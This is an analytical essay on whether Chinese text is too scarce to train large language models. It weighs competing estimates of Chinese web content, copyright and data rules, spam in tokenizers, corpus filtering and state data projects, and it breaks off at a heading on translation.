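# Is Chinese text too scarce for large language models?

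## What does the scarcity thesis claim, and how much of the web is in Chinese?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from an enormous amount of existing writing, called a corpus. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, the units of text a model processes. A token is usually a word, part of a word, or one or more Chinese characters. The model processes most of its text in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses web pages, books, news, papers and code. Post-training comes later and uses far less material, mainly example answers and human ratings, to shape how the model responds.

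Many Chinese officials, researchers and companies argue that Chinese developers have too little text to feed into this process. According to this argument, the scarcity thesis, Chinese is a small share of the web, and good Chinese text is a smaller share still. Developers of Chinese models are therefore early to hit the "data wall", the point at which they have used all the suitable human-written text they can obtain. They then turn to English text, translations, and synthetic data, which is text that a model has written or rewritten. On this view, a model absorbs the outlook of its training text, so Chinese models end up with values from English sources.

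The fullest statement of the scarcity thesis comes from Li, Feng and Huang (2025), who call for a national corpus platform in *Breaking through “data bottleneck” of AI large models*. Wang and Zhi (2024), from a state research institute for the electronics industry, make much the same case in *推动 AI 高质量数据集建设 促进数据资源开发利用*. Among developers, Yu, Dai and colleagues (2025) write in *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* that a lack of high-quality Chinese datasets often limits Chinese models, and they offer datasets of their own. The Next Web's *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* (2026) brought the argument to English readers again, with support from Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state-affiliated telecoms academy, and the Tsinghua computer scientist Sun Maosong. Most of these people are also proposing a remedy, which doesn't make them wrong but gives them little reason to question the numbers.

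In *Large Language Model's Training Data White Paper*, published by Alibaba's in-house think tank in 2024, Fu, Wang and colleagues deny that a shortage of Chinese text is an important constraint. They argue that facts are the same in either language, so good translation can fill much of the gap. But they do think there is too little text that carries Chinese traditions and mainstream Chinese views.

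The data wall is a concern for developers everywhere, not only in China. Li and colleagues cite the research group Epoch AI, whose forecasters first thought good text might run out as early as 2024 and later moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. Chinese developers would run out sooner only if Chinese text were scarcer than English text, which is why much of the debate is about what percentage of the web is in Chinese.

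### Counting websites

Almost everyone quotes 1.3% as the Chinese share of the web. The figure most likely comes from a long-running table by W3Techs, a service that surveys the software and languages of websites. The table, *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), shows Chinese at 2.8% of websites in January 2015 and 1.1% in January 2026. The monthly version, *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), shows Chinese back at 1.3% in August 2026, in twelfth place just below Turkish, with English at 49.5%.

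According to its *Technologies Overview*, W3Techs counts sites rather than pages, leaves out sites without useful content, and treats all the subdomains of a domain as one site. A site with ten pages therefore counts as much as one with ten million. W3Techs usually looks at only a few sample pages per site, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Counting websites is a strange way to measure training data. Fu and colleagues report that the Chinese text behind Alibaba's Qwen models comes mainly from Zhihu (a question-and-answer site), the encyclopedia Baidu Baike and the answers service Baidu Zhidao. Both Baidu services are under baidu.com, so the W3Techs rules would count the main Chinese sources of a leading model family as two websites.

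The trend is less reliable than the level. German's share fell from 6.0% in January 2019 to 2.0% in January 2022, then climbed back to 5.9% by 2026. Two-thirds of the German web is unlikely to have vanished and then returned, so the sample or the method probably changed. The Chinese figures cover the same years and may be affected too. Wang and Zhi trace the Chinese share back to 4.3% in 2013 and interpret its decline as a 70% fall in the number of Chinese web pages. But the share of sites in Chinese could have fallen even if the number of Chinese pages grew, as long as other languages grew faster.

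### The problem of multilingual sites

The most persistent critic of these figures is OBDILCI, the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity on the Internet, a civil society group that has worked on the question since 1998. Its complaint is about sites in more than one language, and OBDILCI's *W3Techs Multilingualism Bias* makes the point with an imaginary web of five sites and 62 pages:

- a site with 10 English pages
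- a site with 5 English and 5 French pages
- a site with 10 pages each in English, French and Spanish
- a site with 2 French pages
- a site with 10 Spanish pages

English accounts for 25 of the 62 pages, or 40%. If we instead assign each site a single language, choosing English whenever the site offers it, three of the five sites (60%) count as English. Spanish drops from 32% of pages to 20% of sites, and French from 27% to 20%.

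OBDILCI suspects that W3Techs counts each site under only one language, and that it defaults to English when a site has several. The first part seems right, because the W3Techs percentages for mid-August 2026 add up to 99.6%. If a site could count under several languages, the total would be well over 100%, since OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) puts the average at three languages per site for the million most visited sites. Whether W3Techs defaults to English remains a guess.

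The proposed correction divides the English share by the average number of language versions per site. In the example, five sites have eight versions, an average of 1.6, so 60% becomes 37.5%, close to the true 40%. For the real web, OBDILCI took the average to be about two and cut English from 50% to 25%. The same division does not work for Chinese. If English is the default, the Chinese figure covers only Chinese sites with no English version, and the table does not show how many Chinese sites have one.

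Another possible fault is specific to Chinese. OBDILCI's *Comparison between different approaches to measure proportion of languages on line* reports that half the Chinese sites inspected by hand declared their language as English in the page code. If W3Techs relies on that label, it misses those sites. But the inspection covered only about a thousand sites, in random batches of 100, so it cannot have included very many Chinese ones.

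How far could all this move the 1.3%? Probably not very far on its own. OBDILCI's own figure for the million most visited sites, where it does allow for several languages per site, is 2.77% Chinese. That is about double the W3Techs number. (OBDILCI also describes the W3Techs survey as covering only those million sites, which looks wrong: W3Techs' *Usage of content languages broken down by ranking* (2026) gives English 49.5% overall and 47.3% within the top million, so the full sample must be wider.)

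Another count suggests that the choice of sites matters more. Dataprovider.com, a company that crawls nearly all existing websites, reported in *What languages does the web speak?* that about 10% of sites were in Chinese and 51% in English. Its data date from January 2023, when W3Techs put Chinese at 1.6% and English at 57.7%. Both companies assigned one language per site. Their English figures are close but their Chinese figures differ sixfold, so the multilingual problem can't be the main reason for the gap.

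The two counts use different samples, and perhaps different ways of detecting languages. Dataprovider.com told OBDILCI that its count covered 99 million sites from 62 countries, while W3Techs excludes spam, parked domains and other sites it judges irrelevant. The lower figure is the better guide for someone building a corpus if the Chinese sites missing from it are mostly junk, but the higher figure is better if they are ordinary small sites that foreign rankings overlook. Neither company has published enough detail to show which is the case.

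### Counting pages, and modelling them

Pages are a better unit than sites because a corpus consists of pages. Developers filter many of their training corpora from Common Crawl, a free public archive. Common Crawl publishes the percentage of its HTML pages in each language, based on the main language its software detects. Wang and Zhi put the Chinese share at 4.8%, more than three times the Chinese share of websites, but they don't say which crawl they used.

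Common Crawl stresses that its crawl is only a sample of the web. The June 2026 crawl held about 2.1 billion pages, against a rough estimate of 50 billion for the whole web. The sample also leans towards English. In December 2024 Common Crawl started a project to correct this "overrepresentation of English-language content" by asking speakers of other languages to send in web addresses. So 4.8% may well understate the share of the web that is in Chinese. It is still the right figure for a developer who starts from Common Crawl, but it doesn't limit a company that has its own crawler or a platform with many users.

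In April 2026 OBDILCI put Chinese at 19.04% of all web pages, almost level with English at 20.08%. This would seem to refute the scarcity thesis.

The number is an estimate, not a count of pages, and Pimienta, Blanco and de Oliveira (2023) describe how they produce it in *The method behind the unprecedented production of indicators*. They multiply the number of speakers of each language in each country by the percentage of people there who are online, then use the results to calculate each language's share of the world's connected speakers. They assume as a baseline that content follows demand, so a language with a tenth of the connected speakers would have about a tenth of the content. They then adjust that baseline up or down using many indicators, such as traffic, subscriptions, online services and the languages that applications support. Most of these indicators exist only by country,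 so they convert them into figures for each language using the same speaker numbers.

OBDILCI calls its result an approximation, not a measurement. It compares its method to estimating the height of a wave at the shore from a list of everything that must affect it, without knowing the physics. The margin of error is plus or minus 20%, which would mean roughly 15% to 23% for Chinese. Pimienta and colleagues say that this margin is itself an empirical estimate, not based on a statistical computation.

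Estimating the amount of Chinese content from the number of Chinese users comes close to assuming the answer to this question, though the method may be good enough for most languages. Part of the scarcity thesis is that Chinese users leave unusually little text on the open web for their numbers, because so much of it stays inside closed apps or has disappeared. A model that derives content from users will almost automatically give Chinese a large share. It would show a shortfall only if its indicators reflected one, and country-level data on traffic or subscriptions wouldn't necessarily do so.

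The only outside support comes from Netsweeper, a web-filtering company, which reported in June 2023 that 19.8% of pages were in Chinese and 26.3% in English, after running language detection on 12 billion pages. If true, that would be by far the largest direct count. OBDILCI would like to rely on these figures, which are strikingly close to its own model's, but it asked Netsweeper several times how it had chosen the pages and got no reply. A filtering company could easily have an unusual sample, so it's hard to give the figures much weight until someone knows which pages were counted.

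That leaves a large gap between OBDILCI's own figures of 2.77% for the most visited sites and 19.04% for the whole web. The group attributes the gap to the ranking lists, whose sources favour European languages. This is plausible, because foreign trackers measure China's internet traffic poorly. It also means that most of the 19% lies outside the sites on those lists, where the evidence is a model and one unexplained count.

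### How 1.3% became a share of training data

In the Alibaba white paper, Fu and colleagues write that English makes up 59.8% of the world's websites and Chinese 1.3%. They give no source or date, but the figures fit the W3Techs series. In that series, the English share passed through 59.8% twice, rising in 2020 and falling in 2022. The Chinese share was 1.4% at the start and end of 2020 and 1.3% in January 2022, so the figures most likely date from 2022. By January 2024, the English share had dropped to 52.2%.

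Wang and Zhi repeat the same two numbers, but they write that among the world's websites, English *corpora* account for 59.8% and Chinese corpora for 1.3%. This wording makes a count of sites sound like a count of text. They later credit W3Techs with an English share of 60.6% in 2024, which the company's own table contradicts.

The next version of the claim is about training data rather than websites. In a 2024 feature on the document-processing firm Intsig, KrASIA reported that Gao Wen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, had said Chinese makes up 1.3% of a global dataset of "around 50 billion data points" used to train language models. The article doesn't name a dataset, cite a speech, or explain what a data point is. No single global training dataset exists, since each developer assembles its own.

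Gao's 1.3% is probably the website figure retold, but the evidence is circumstantial. The digits match, the website version was circulating widely that year, and Wang and Zhi's wording shows how easily one claim can turn into the other. But Gao's remark also gives a size, which the website figure never had, so Gao may have meant a particular collection, and nobody can rule that out without the original remark. Either way, 1.3% is not a finding about training data in general, and it is well below the 4.8% that Wang and Zhi report for Common Crawl.

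In August 2026 The Next Web still credited W3Techs with the finding that Chinese is 1.3% of "global web content", although W3Techs measures the share of websites, not the amount of content. The 1.3% figure was current again by then, having dipped to 1.1% and recovered.

### Eight times as much English?

Li and colleagues use a different comparison: English text and data amount to about eight times the Chinese. They cite only "relevant data". The published estimates give very different ratios:

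| Estimate | What it covers | Chinese | English | English for each unit of Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W3Techs, August 2026 | Sites, one language each | 1.3% | 49.5% | 38 |
| OBDILCI, April 2026 | Million most visited sites, several languages each | 2.77% | 21.77% | 8 |
| Dataprovider.com, January 2023 | Sites in 62 countries, one language each | about 10% | 51% | 5 |
| Netsweeper, June 2023 | 12 billion pages, selection unknown | 19.8% | 26.3% | 1.3 |
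| OBDILCI, April 2026 | Whole web, modelled | 19.04% | 20.08% | 1.1 |

Eight to one is in the middle of that range. It also looks reasonable for Common Crawl, where it would imply an English share of about 38%. The match with OBDILCI's top million is a coincidence, since Li and colleagues published a year earlier. The claim is therefore plausible but unsupported. It is also much milder than 1.3% against 59.8%, a ratio of 46 to one, so people who cite both figures together are describing two quite different shortages.

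The strongest version of the thesis is that Chinese makes up less than 1% of good training text, but no traceable count supports this figure. It could be true, because quality filters might treat languages differently. Chinese makes up 4.8% of pages, so its share would fall below 1% only if its pages passed the filters at less than about a fifth of the rate of all other pages. Anyone making the claim would need to show that gap in pass rates and say what the filter was.

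These percentages don't show how much text is left after filtering. Fu and colleagues note that the developers of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, kept 570 gigabytes out of 45 terabytes of raw text, or a little over 1%. When filtering removes nearly everything, modest differences in how much spam or duplication a language's text contains can outweigh large differences in its raw share. None of the estimates in the table measures quality, length or repetition, and none is in tokens.

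These figures are also all shares, while a developer needs to know the amount of text. At 4.8%, one monthly crawl of 2.1 billion pages would contain about 100 million Chinese pages. A percentage of the web does not measure how many of those pages are worth reading, or the amount of better Chinese writing that crawlers cannot reach.

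## Why is usable Chinese text hard to obtain, and what is being built?

Much of what people in China write never reaches the open web. They post it on WeChat and Douyin, whose owners, Tencent and ByteDance, keep other developers from collecting it. Both companies also train language models, so they may benefit from their rivals' shortage of text.

Public records have also become harder to get. Court judgments make good training text because they are authoritative and well structured. Fu and colleagues report that Chinese courts posted more than 23 million of them in 2020 but only 3 million in 2023, up to December. The courts also planned to open a national database in January 2024 that only their own staff could search. The judgments still exist, so the government could end this shortage by publishing them again.

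By 2024 China had digitised fewer than 30% of its ancient books. Scanning the rest would probably help a model more with history and literature than with everyday Chinese, because classical Chinese is so different from the modern language.

Companies also share little of the text they do have. Fu and colleagues found only 11% as many Chinese datasets as English ones on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and datasets. They explain that companies often don't know who owns their training text, so publishing it would be a legal risk. Yu and colleagues add that the developers of Qwen2, GLM and DeepSeek, three leading Chinese model families, rely mostly on proprietary data. Open corpora are therefore a poor guide to how much text the big developers hold, and academic teams' complaints about small open Chinese datasets may not apply to companies such as Alibaba.

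### Copyright, privacy and safety rules

Chinese copyright law requires a developer to get permission before training on someone's work. Lin (2025) explains in *Study on constraints and policy responses* that the law lists 13 exceptions, but none clearly covers model training. China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI require lawful sources and forbid developers to infringe rights during training, but they leave open whether unlicensed copying counts as infringement. Fu and colleagues point out that the draft rules were stricter because they banned any infringing material from training data.

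Some publishers, including Huaxia, now forbid AI training on their books. Owners of academic text have also become protective. Lin describes a dispute between CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers, and Metaso, whose AI search engine used CNKI's records. Metaso argued that it used only titles, abstracts and similar details, and that this was fair use, but it stopped indexing CNKI in 2024. The dispute was about search rather than training, but a developer who wanted the full papers would have a weaker defence than Metaso.

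Lin wants China to add an exception for text and data mining, as the EU and Britain have done. Fu and colleagues go further and argue that training already is, or should be, fair use, a reading that would greatly benefit Alibaba.

Lin argues that companies cannot confirm that everyone mentioned in their data has consented, and that the rules on anonymising data are vague and expensive to follow. Fu and colleagues reply that language models don't need personal information and lose little when developers remove it. Fu and colleagues seem closer to the truth about text, because Lin's examples of anonymisation damaging a model involve images and video for self-driving cars and robots.

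The most detailed rules on training text are in TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. Developers must check each source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is unlawful or harmful. They can therefore lose many acceptable pages along with the bad ones. They also must not collect any page whose owner has barred crawlers, which gives legal backing to the closed platforms.

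Under TC260-003, developers may use foreign text. They should use several sources in each language and, if any are foreign, a "reasonable" combination of foreign and domestic sources, but the document sets no ratio. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on it, took effect in November 2025.

### Spam in the open text

The Chinese web pages that developers can reach contain a lot of junk. This became clear in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o with a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. MIT Technology Review reported that the longest Chinese token in the tokenizer's vocabulary was an advertisement for free Japanese pornography. A later article in the magazine, quoted in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024), said that more than 90 of the 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam sites.

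The Language Log post wrongly states, on this basis, that such phrases made up 90% of the language used to train the model. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary from a sample of text, starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the neighbouring pair that occurs most often. A ten-character phrase becomes one token only if it recurs a huge number of times in the same form. Unlike ordinary writers, spammers repeat phrases this way, so a list of the longest tokens greatly exaggerates the amount of spam. The tokenizer's sample may also differ from the model's training text, as one commenter on the post pointed out.

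For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a panel of experts review GPT-4o's Chinese tokens of more than two characters. The experts labelled 773 as polluted, mostly by gambling and pornography. The paper's abstract puts gambling and pornography at more than 23% of all the tokens reviewed, but its table implies 41%. Using a model trained on the experts' labels, the team then found 48 polluted Chinese tokens of this length in the vocabulary of recent Qwen models, 17 in DeepSeek's and none in that of the older GPT-4.

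GPT-4o could repeat 96% of normal Chinese tokens on request but only 54% of the polluted ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the polluted tokens appeared in the pretraining data but not in later stages of training. Alternatively, OpenAI may have filtered out the spam after building the tokenizer, so the tokens rarely appeared in the training data at all.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that 2–3% of the Chinese content in mC4, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, is polluted with spam. One normal news article had spam above and below it, including a gambling phrase repeated 67 times. A developer could cut the spam and keep the article.

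The researchers could only infer a figure for GPT-4o. They measured how a token's position in the vocabulary relates to its frequency in open corpora, then applied that relationship to GPT-4o. They estimate that pages related to a single Japanese porn star make up about 0.5% of its Chinese training data. This assumes that the text sampled to train the tokenizer resembles the model's training corpus, and only OpenAI knows whether it does.

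If 2–3% is roughly right, this kind of spam is too rare to cause a shortage. The larger losses come from pages that are harmless but not worth training on.

### How a team filters a Chinese corpus

CCI3.0-HQ is an example of how developers deal with those pages. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, released the 500-gigabyte dataset in 2024, using text from Chinese news, social media, blogs and other sources. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe its construction in *CCI3.0-HQ*.

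In the first, fairly standard stage, the team excluded websites known for adult or unsafe content, extracted the text with a separate program for each source, and removed near-duplicate documents. They then used simple rules to catch outliers and excessive repetition, and a basic classifier to estimate how likely reliable sources, such as Wikipedia, books or news articles, were to refer to a text. This produced a larger corpus called CCI3.0.

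In the second stage, the team filtered for educational value. It asked Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to score about 145,000 random samples from 0 to 5. People and GPT-4 checked some of the scores and agreed with more than 80% of them. Running such a large model over the whole corpus would have taken too much computing time, so the team used its scores to train a classifier with about 0.5 billion parameters. The classifier rated some 1.5 billion samples, and those that scored at least 3 were kept. Even that took 9,700 hours of computing time on A100 chips.

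The classifier is rather strict. When it marked a text as good, Qwen2-72B had agreed 86% of the time. But its F1 score on good texts, a measure that combines this precision with the share of good texts found, was only 0.53. That implies it found about 38% of the texts that Qwen2-72B considered good and threw away the rest. For a language that is supposed to be short of good text, this is a big loss, and a better classifier could recover some of it without anyone collecting a single new page. (The equivalent classifier for English web pages found only 2% of the good Chinese texts, so a Chinese one was clearly necessary.)

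To test the result, the team trained small models of 0.5 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. In one experiment the tokens were 30% Chinese, 60% English and 10% computer code. In the other, they were all Chinese. The team compared CCI3.0-HQ with the unfiltered CCI3.0 and two older open corpora, SkyPile and WanJuan-v1. The Chinese score is the average accuracy on C-Eval and CMMLU, two sets of four-option exam-style questions, and the English score is the average across eight tests.

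| Source of the Chinese text | Chinese score, 30% Chinese | English score, 30% Chinese | Chinese score, all Chinese | English score, all Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WanJuan-v1 | 0.280 | 0.410 | 0.289 | 0.332 |
| SkyPile | 0.287 | 0.413 | 0.304 | 0.336 |
| CCI3.0 | 0.285 | 0.413 | 0.295 | 0.334 |
| CCI3.0-HQ | 0.303 | 0.418 | 0.329 | 0.355 |

CCI3.0-HQ scored highest in every column. The model trained on 30 billion tokens of it scored 0.303 in Chinese, slightly above the 0.295 of the model trained on 100 billion tokens of unfiltered CCI3.0. Filtering seems to have helped more than having over three times as much Chinese text, but the comparison isn't clean because the model trained on filtered text also learned from English and code.

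I wouldn't lean on the exact numbers, because guessing would score 0.25 and all these models are barely above it.

The filter also favours educational text, and both Chinese tests consist of exam questions. Training on text chosen this way could easily raise a model's exam scores without improving its fiction or conversation.

### Open corpora that reuse each other

Other teams have released larger collections. ChineseWebText (2023) offered 1.42 terabytes of Common Crawl text with a quality score for each document, including a cleaner 600-gigabyte subset. MAP-CC (2024) had about 800 billion Chinese tokens from web pages, books, papers and encyclopedias. Its developers tested it by training a 2-billion-parameter model mostly on Chinese text. Both collections are now mainly of historical interest. The Beijing Academy's CCI4.0 (2025) has 5.2 terabytes of Chinese web text, about ten times as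 much as CCI3.0-HQ, and 22.5 terabytes of English.

The OpenCSG corpus from Yu and colleagues consists largely of text selected from earlier releases. The first version of its main dataset has about 200 billion tokens and draws on five sources, including SkyPile and the books in MAP-CC. The second has 420 billion tokens and adds text from CCI3.0, ChineseWebText, WanJuan and others. Adding up the sizes of all these corpora would therefore count much of the text two or three times.

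Yu and colleagues used nearly the same method as the CCI3.0-HQ team, in which a Qwen model scores samples and a smaller model is trained on the scores. Only 17.5% of the source text scored above 3, which they regard as a sign that valuable Chinese text is scarce. But most text in any language would fail this test. FineWeb-Edu, the English corpus whose method both teams copied, kept about 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, or 9%. A low pass rate is therefore weak evidence of a specifically Chinese shortage. The comparison doesn't show that Chinese text is better, because the scoring models and starting material were different.

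They tested the first version against a random sample of the same size from the unfiltered sources, using a model with 2 billion parameters. The filtered text gave clearly higher scores on C-Eval and CMMLU, although most of the gain appeared suddenly, after about 45,000 training steps. They expected the second version to do much better, but hadn't yet trained a model on it.

### What the state is building

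The state's own releases of general Chinese text are small. Version 4.0 of the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, which the Cybersecurity Association of China published in September 2026, contains 120 gigabytes. The technology site IT之家 reported in *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026) that the association built it with the national internet emergency centre and companies including Baidu, Zhihu and iFlytek, under the guidance of the internet regulator. Developers can get it after registering and verifying their identity.

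A Chinese character usually takes up three bytes, so the Basic Corpus, at 120 gigabytes, holds at most about 40 billion characters, and probably fewer tokens. That would be less than 0.3% of the training corpus of DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, which Li and colleagues put at 14.8 trillion tokens. The Basic Corpus probably appeals to developers mainly because they can trust where the text came from, when ownership is so often unclear.

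In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026) launched AoCang, a separate corpus of research papers, patents, books and scientific data. Nearly 100 research institutions helped to develop it, according to China Daily's *China unveils corpus to push advanced tech research* (2026). Copyright makes papers and books hard to collect, so AoCang could matter more than another crawl of the web.

Li and colleagues propose a bigger project, a national corpus platform. A central office would set standards and keep a catalogue, and regional platforms would store the text and supply it on request. They suggest four possible operators: the National Data Administration, an experienced state institute, a group of regional governments, or the state telecoms companies. The platform would serve the public and sell some products to cover its costs.

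Lin's version of a national platform would give public agencies such as courts a reason to hand over text, which a catalogue alone wouldn't do. At present each region licenses its public data separately, which Lin compares to a motorway with many independent toll booths. Under Lin's plan, companies would apply once for data from the whole country, agencies would receive part of the income, and a senior official in each agency would be responsible for opening its data. Private publishers, which a catalogue wouldn't persuade either, would still need a separate deal. *Construction, Sharing and Opening of AI Public Corpora* (2026), a study of local governments, describes China's shared corpora as still at an early, exploratory stage, so neither platform would start from a strong base.

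### Datasets that are mostly not text

The largest state programme instead aims to produce "high-quality industry datasets". The National Data Administration published the plan on 8 June 2026. *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions to Accelerate the Development* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2026) summarises it. The six actions cover supply, labelling, quality, industrial use, management and the commercial value of data. By the end of 2028 the agency wants "a range of" datasets that companies have tested in real applications. The summary gives no target for the amount of Chinese text or the number of datasets.

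An earlier draft of the plan, translated in CSET's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), defines these datasets as processed industry data that developers can use directly to train AI models. *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) lists the sectors, including manufacturing, farming, energy, transport, self-driving cars and robots. The plan covers code, images, audio and video as well as text. Sensor readings may be very useful to a factory without improving a chatbot's Chinese. The plan also encourages companies to pay for data, which could bring more text onto the market but make it harder for small developers to afford.

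Official totals combine all these kinds of data. GDN Online (2026) reported in August that China had built more than 126,000 high-quality datasets, totaling more than 1,815 petabytes, up more than 89% since March. The "high-quality" label seems broad. A *People's Daily* article on 网易, *中文互联网基础语料4．0等三类高质量数据集正式发布* (2026), applies it to the Basic Corpus, to a collection of cybersecurity data, and to a set of 100,000 texts and 100,000 images for research on detecting AI-generated content.

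The average dataset in the official total is about 14 terabytes, or 120 times the size of the Basic Corpus. Nearly all of the 1,815 petabytes must be something other than Chinese text, because that much text would contain more than 400 million characters for every person in China.

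## Do Chinese models run out of training text sooner?

When a developer runs out of Chinese training text depends on how many usable tokens exist and how many a model needs. The usual starting point is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024), which estimates that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of public, human-written text worth training on.

To get there, Villalobos and colleagues took the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index and the average amount of text on a page, which gave about 510 trillion tokens. They judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of this, then raised the figure again because a model can train on the same text several times. The result is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Multiplying it by the competing estimates of the Chinese share gives wildly different amounts:

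| Chinese share | What the share measures | Chinese tokens, from 300 trillion | Chinese tokens, from 100–1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | Websites (W3Techs) | 3.9 trillion | 1.3–13 trillion |
| 4.8% | Pages in Common Crawl | 14.4 trillion | 4.8–48 trillion |
| 19% | All web pages, modelled (OBDILCI) | 57 trillion | 19–190 trillion |

This is only an illustration, because a language's share of sites or pages can differ from its share of tokens. Google's index may also miss many Chinese sites, since Google doesn't run its search engine in mainland China.

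DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 119 languages, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). If 60% of each model's training text were Chinese, DeepSeek would have needed 8.9 trillion Chinese tokens and Alibaba 21.6 trillion. Both amounts exceed the whole supply in the first row of the table. Only DeepSeek's would fit within the supply in the second row, and both would fit easily within the third.

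Demand for training text has grown so fast that even a large difference in supply changes when it runs out by only a few years. In the same forecast, Villalobos and colleagues found that the training sets of notable language models had grown about 2.4-fold a year. Suppose a developer uses equal amounts of Chinese and English and keeps growing its training set at that rate. If English text is eight times as plentiful, as Li and colleagues claim, the developer runs out of Chinese about 2.4 years before English. At the W3Techs ratio of 38 to 1, the gap is a little over four years, and at OBDILCI's 1.1 to 1 it is about six weeks.

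### How much of the training text is Chinese?

TechNode reported that Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, told a press conference in August 2025 that most Chinese models now train on data that is more than 60% Chinese, and some on as much as 80%.

Published language mixes are well below that. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used four English tokens for every Chinese one, or 20% Chinese. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) used a ratio of two to one, or 33% Chinese. *Various Lengths, Constant Speed* (2024) lists a corpus of 2,026 billion tokens, of which 555 billion (27%) are Chinese, 743 billion are English and 689 billion are code. The team used less than half of the code, so Chinese was probably about 35% of the data the model trained on.

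For the larger commercial models, the share of Chinese in the training text is mostly guesswork. *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2024), a comparison of 35 models, assumes that English made up 50% of the training tokens for Qwen1.5 and Qwen2 and 70% for Yi-1.5, another Chinese model, which would leave at most 50% and 30% for Chinese. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives no separate percentages for English and Chinese, only that together they make up more than half of the corpus. Qwen3's developers give no Chinese share. For *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026), researchers had to invent six possible mixes of training data because the developers of three newer models, Qwen3.8, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and MiniCPM5-2B, had not disclosed theirs.

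TechNode's report doesn't explain what Liu was counting. Leaving out code would raise the Chinese share of the *Various Lengths* corpus only to 42%, still below his 60–80%. Liu may have meant post-training data, or he may have counted the many small models that companies adapt for a single Chinese industry. Either seems more likely than a claim about the pretraining of leading models, since he was also promoting China's specialised datasets. If he did mean pretraining, his figure weakens part of the scarcity thesis, because a model trained on that much Chinese text doesn't rely heavily on English.

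A third is a more realistic guess than 60% for the Chinese share of training tokens. At that share, DeepSeek-V3 would have needed about 4.9 trillion Chinese tokens and Qwen3 about 12 trillion. Both amounts are below the 14.4 trillion implied by Common Crawl's page share, but a corpus twice the size of Qwen3's would need about 24 trillion.

### Alibaba's case that quantity matters little

Fu and colleagues rely partly on translation to make up for scarce Chinese text. They also say the order of training can help a model learn a language with relatively little text.

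Fu and colleagues give the example of SeaLLM, Alibaba's model for South-East Asian languages. Its developers took Llama 2, an American model, and continued its pretraining, first on documents in English, Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian, and then mainly on languages with less text, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese. They therefore treated Chinese as one of the languages with more text. Fu and colleagues give no test results, so the example shows that Alibaba uses this technique but not how much text the technique saves.

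Elsewhere, the white paper acknowledges that a shortage of training data has to some extent held back China's efforts to catch up in foundation models. That passage is about training data in general and argues for looser rules on collecting it. It doesn't contradict the white paper's view of Chinese text, but it weakens any suggestion that Chinese developers have all the data they want.

### What a model can learn from English

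Llama 3.1 405B, a large American model from 2024, is a useful test of cross-lingual transfer, which is improvement in one language from training on another. Only 8% of Llama 3's training tokens were in languages other than English. With a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, that leaves at most 1.2 trillion for Chinese. DeepSeek tested the model against two Chinese ones before any post-training:

| Chinese test | Skill | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
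|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | Reading comprehension | 79.7 | 76.7 | 78.6 |
| CMRC | Reading comprehension | 76.0 | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| CLUEWSC | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.7 |
| C-Eval | Exam questions | 72.5 | 89.2 | 90.1 |
| CMMLU | Exam questions | 73.7 | 89.5 | 88.8 |
| CCPM | Classical poetry | 78.6 | 88.5 | 92.0 |

Llama did about as well as its Chinese rivals at understanding modern Chinese, but it scored 15 to 18 points lower on the exams and 10 to 13 points lower on classical poetry. On MMLU, a similar test in English, Llama scored 84.4, compared with 85.0 for Qwen2.5 and 87.1 for DeepSeek-V3, so it wasn't weak at exams in general.

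The most likely explanation is that grammar and reading skills carry over from English, while knowledge of Chinese law, history and literature has to come from text about those subjects. Some of the exam gap may instead exist because Chinese developers often use quality filters that favour exam-like training text.

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) studied transfer more systematically, with 774 training runs on a corpus drawn from Common Crawl. One experiment compares pairs of models with 2 billion parameters. The first model trains on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. The second divides its training equally between the target and a helper language until it predicts the target language as well as the first. If that takes 84 billion tokens in total, the helper text made no difference and the score is 0. If it takes only 42 billion, each helper token helped as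 much as a target token and the score is 1. If it takes more than 84 billion, the helper text slowed learning of the target language and the score is negative.

English was among the five most helpful second languages for 19 of 30 languages, more than any other language. But the average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, such as English and Chinese. At this model size, adding a second language usually hurts performance, although the scores improve as models get larger.

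Longpre and colleagues also estimate that a developer who quadruples the number of languages in a model can use 32% less text in each language without losing performance, as long as the model is also 1.4 times as large. That reduction is valuable, but it would not make up for an eightfold shortage.

### Translating English text

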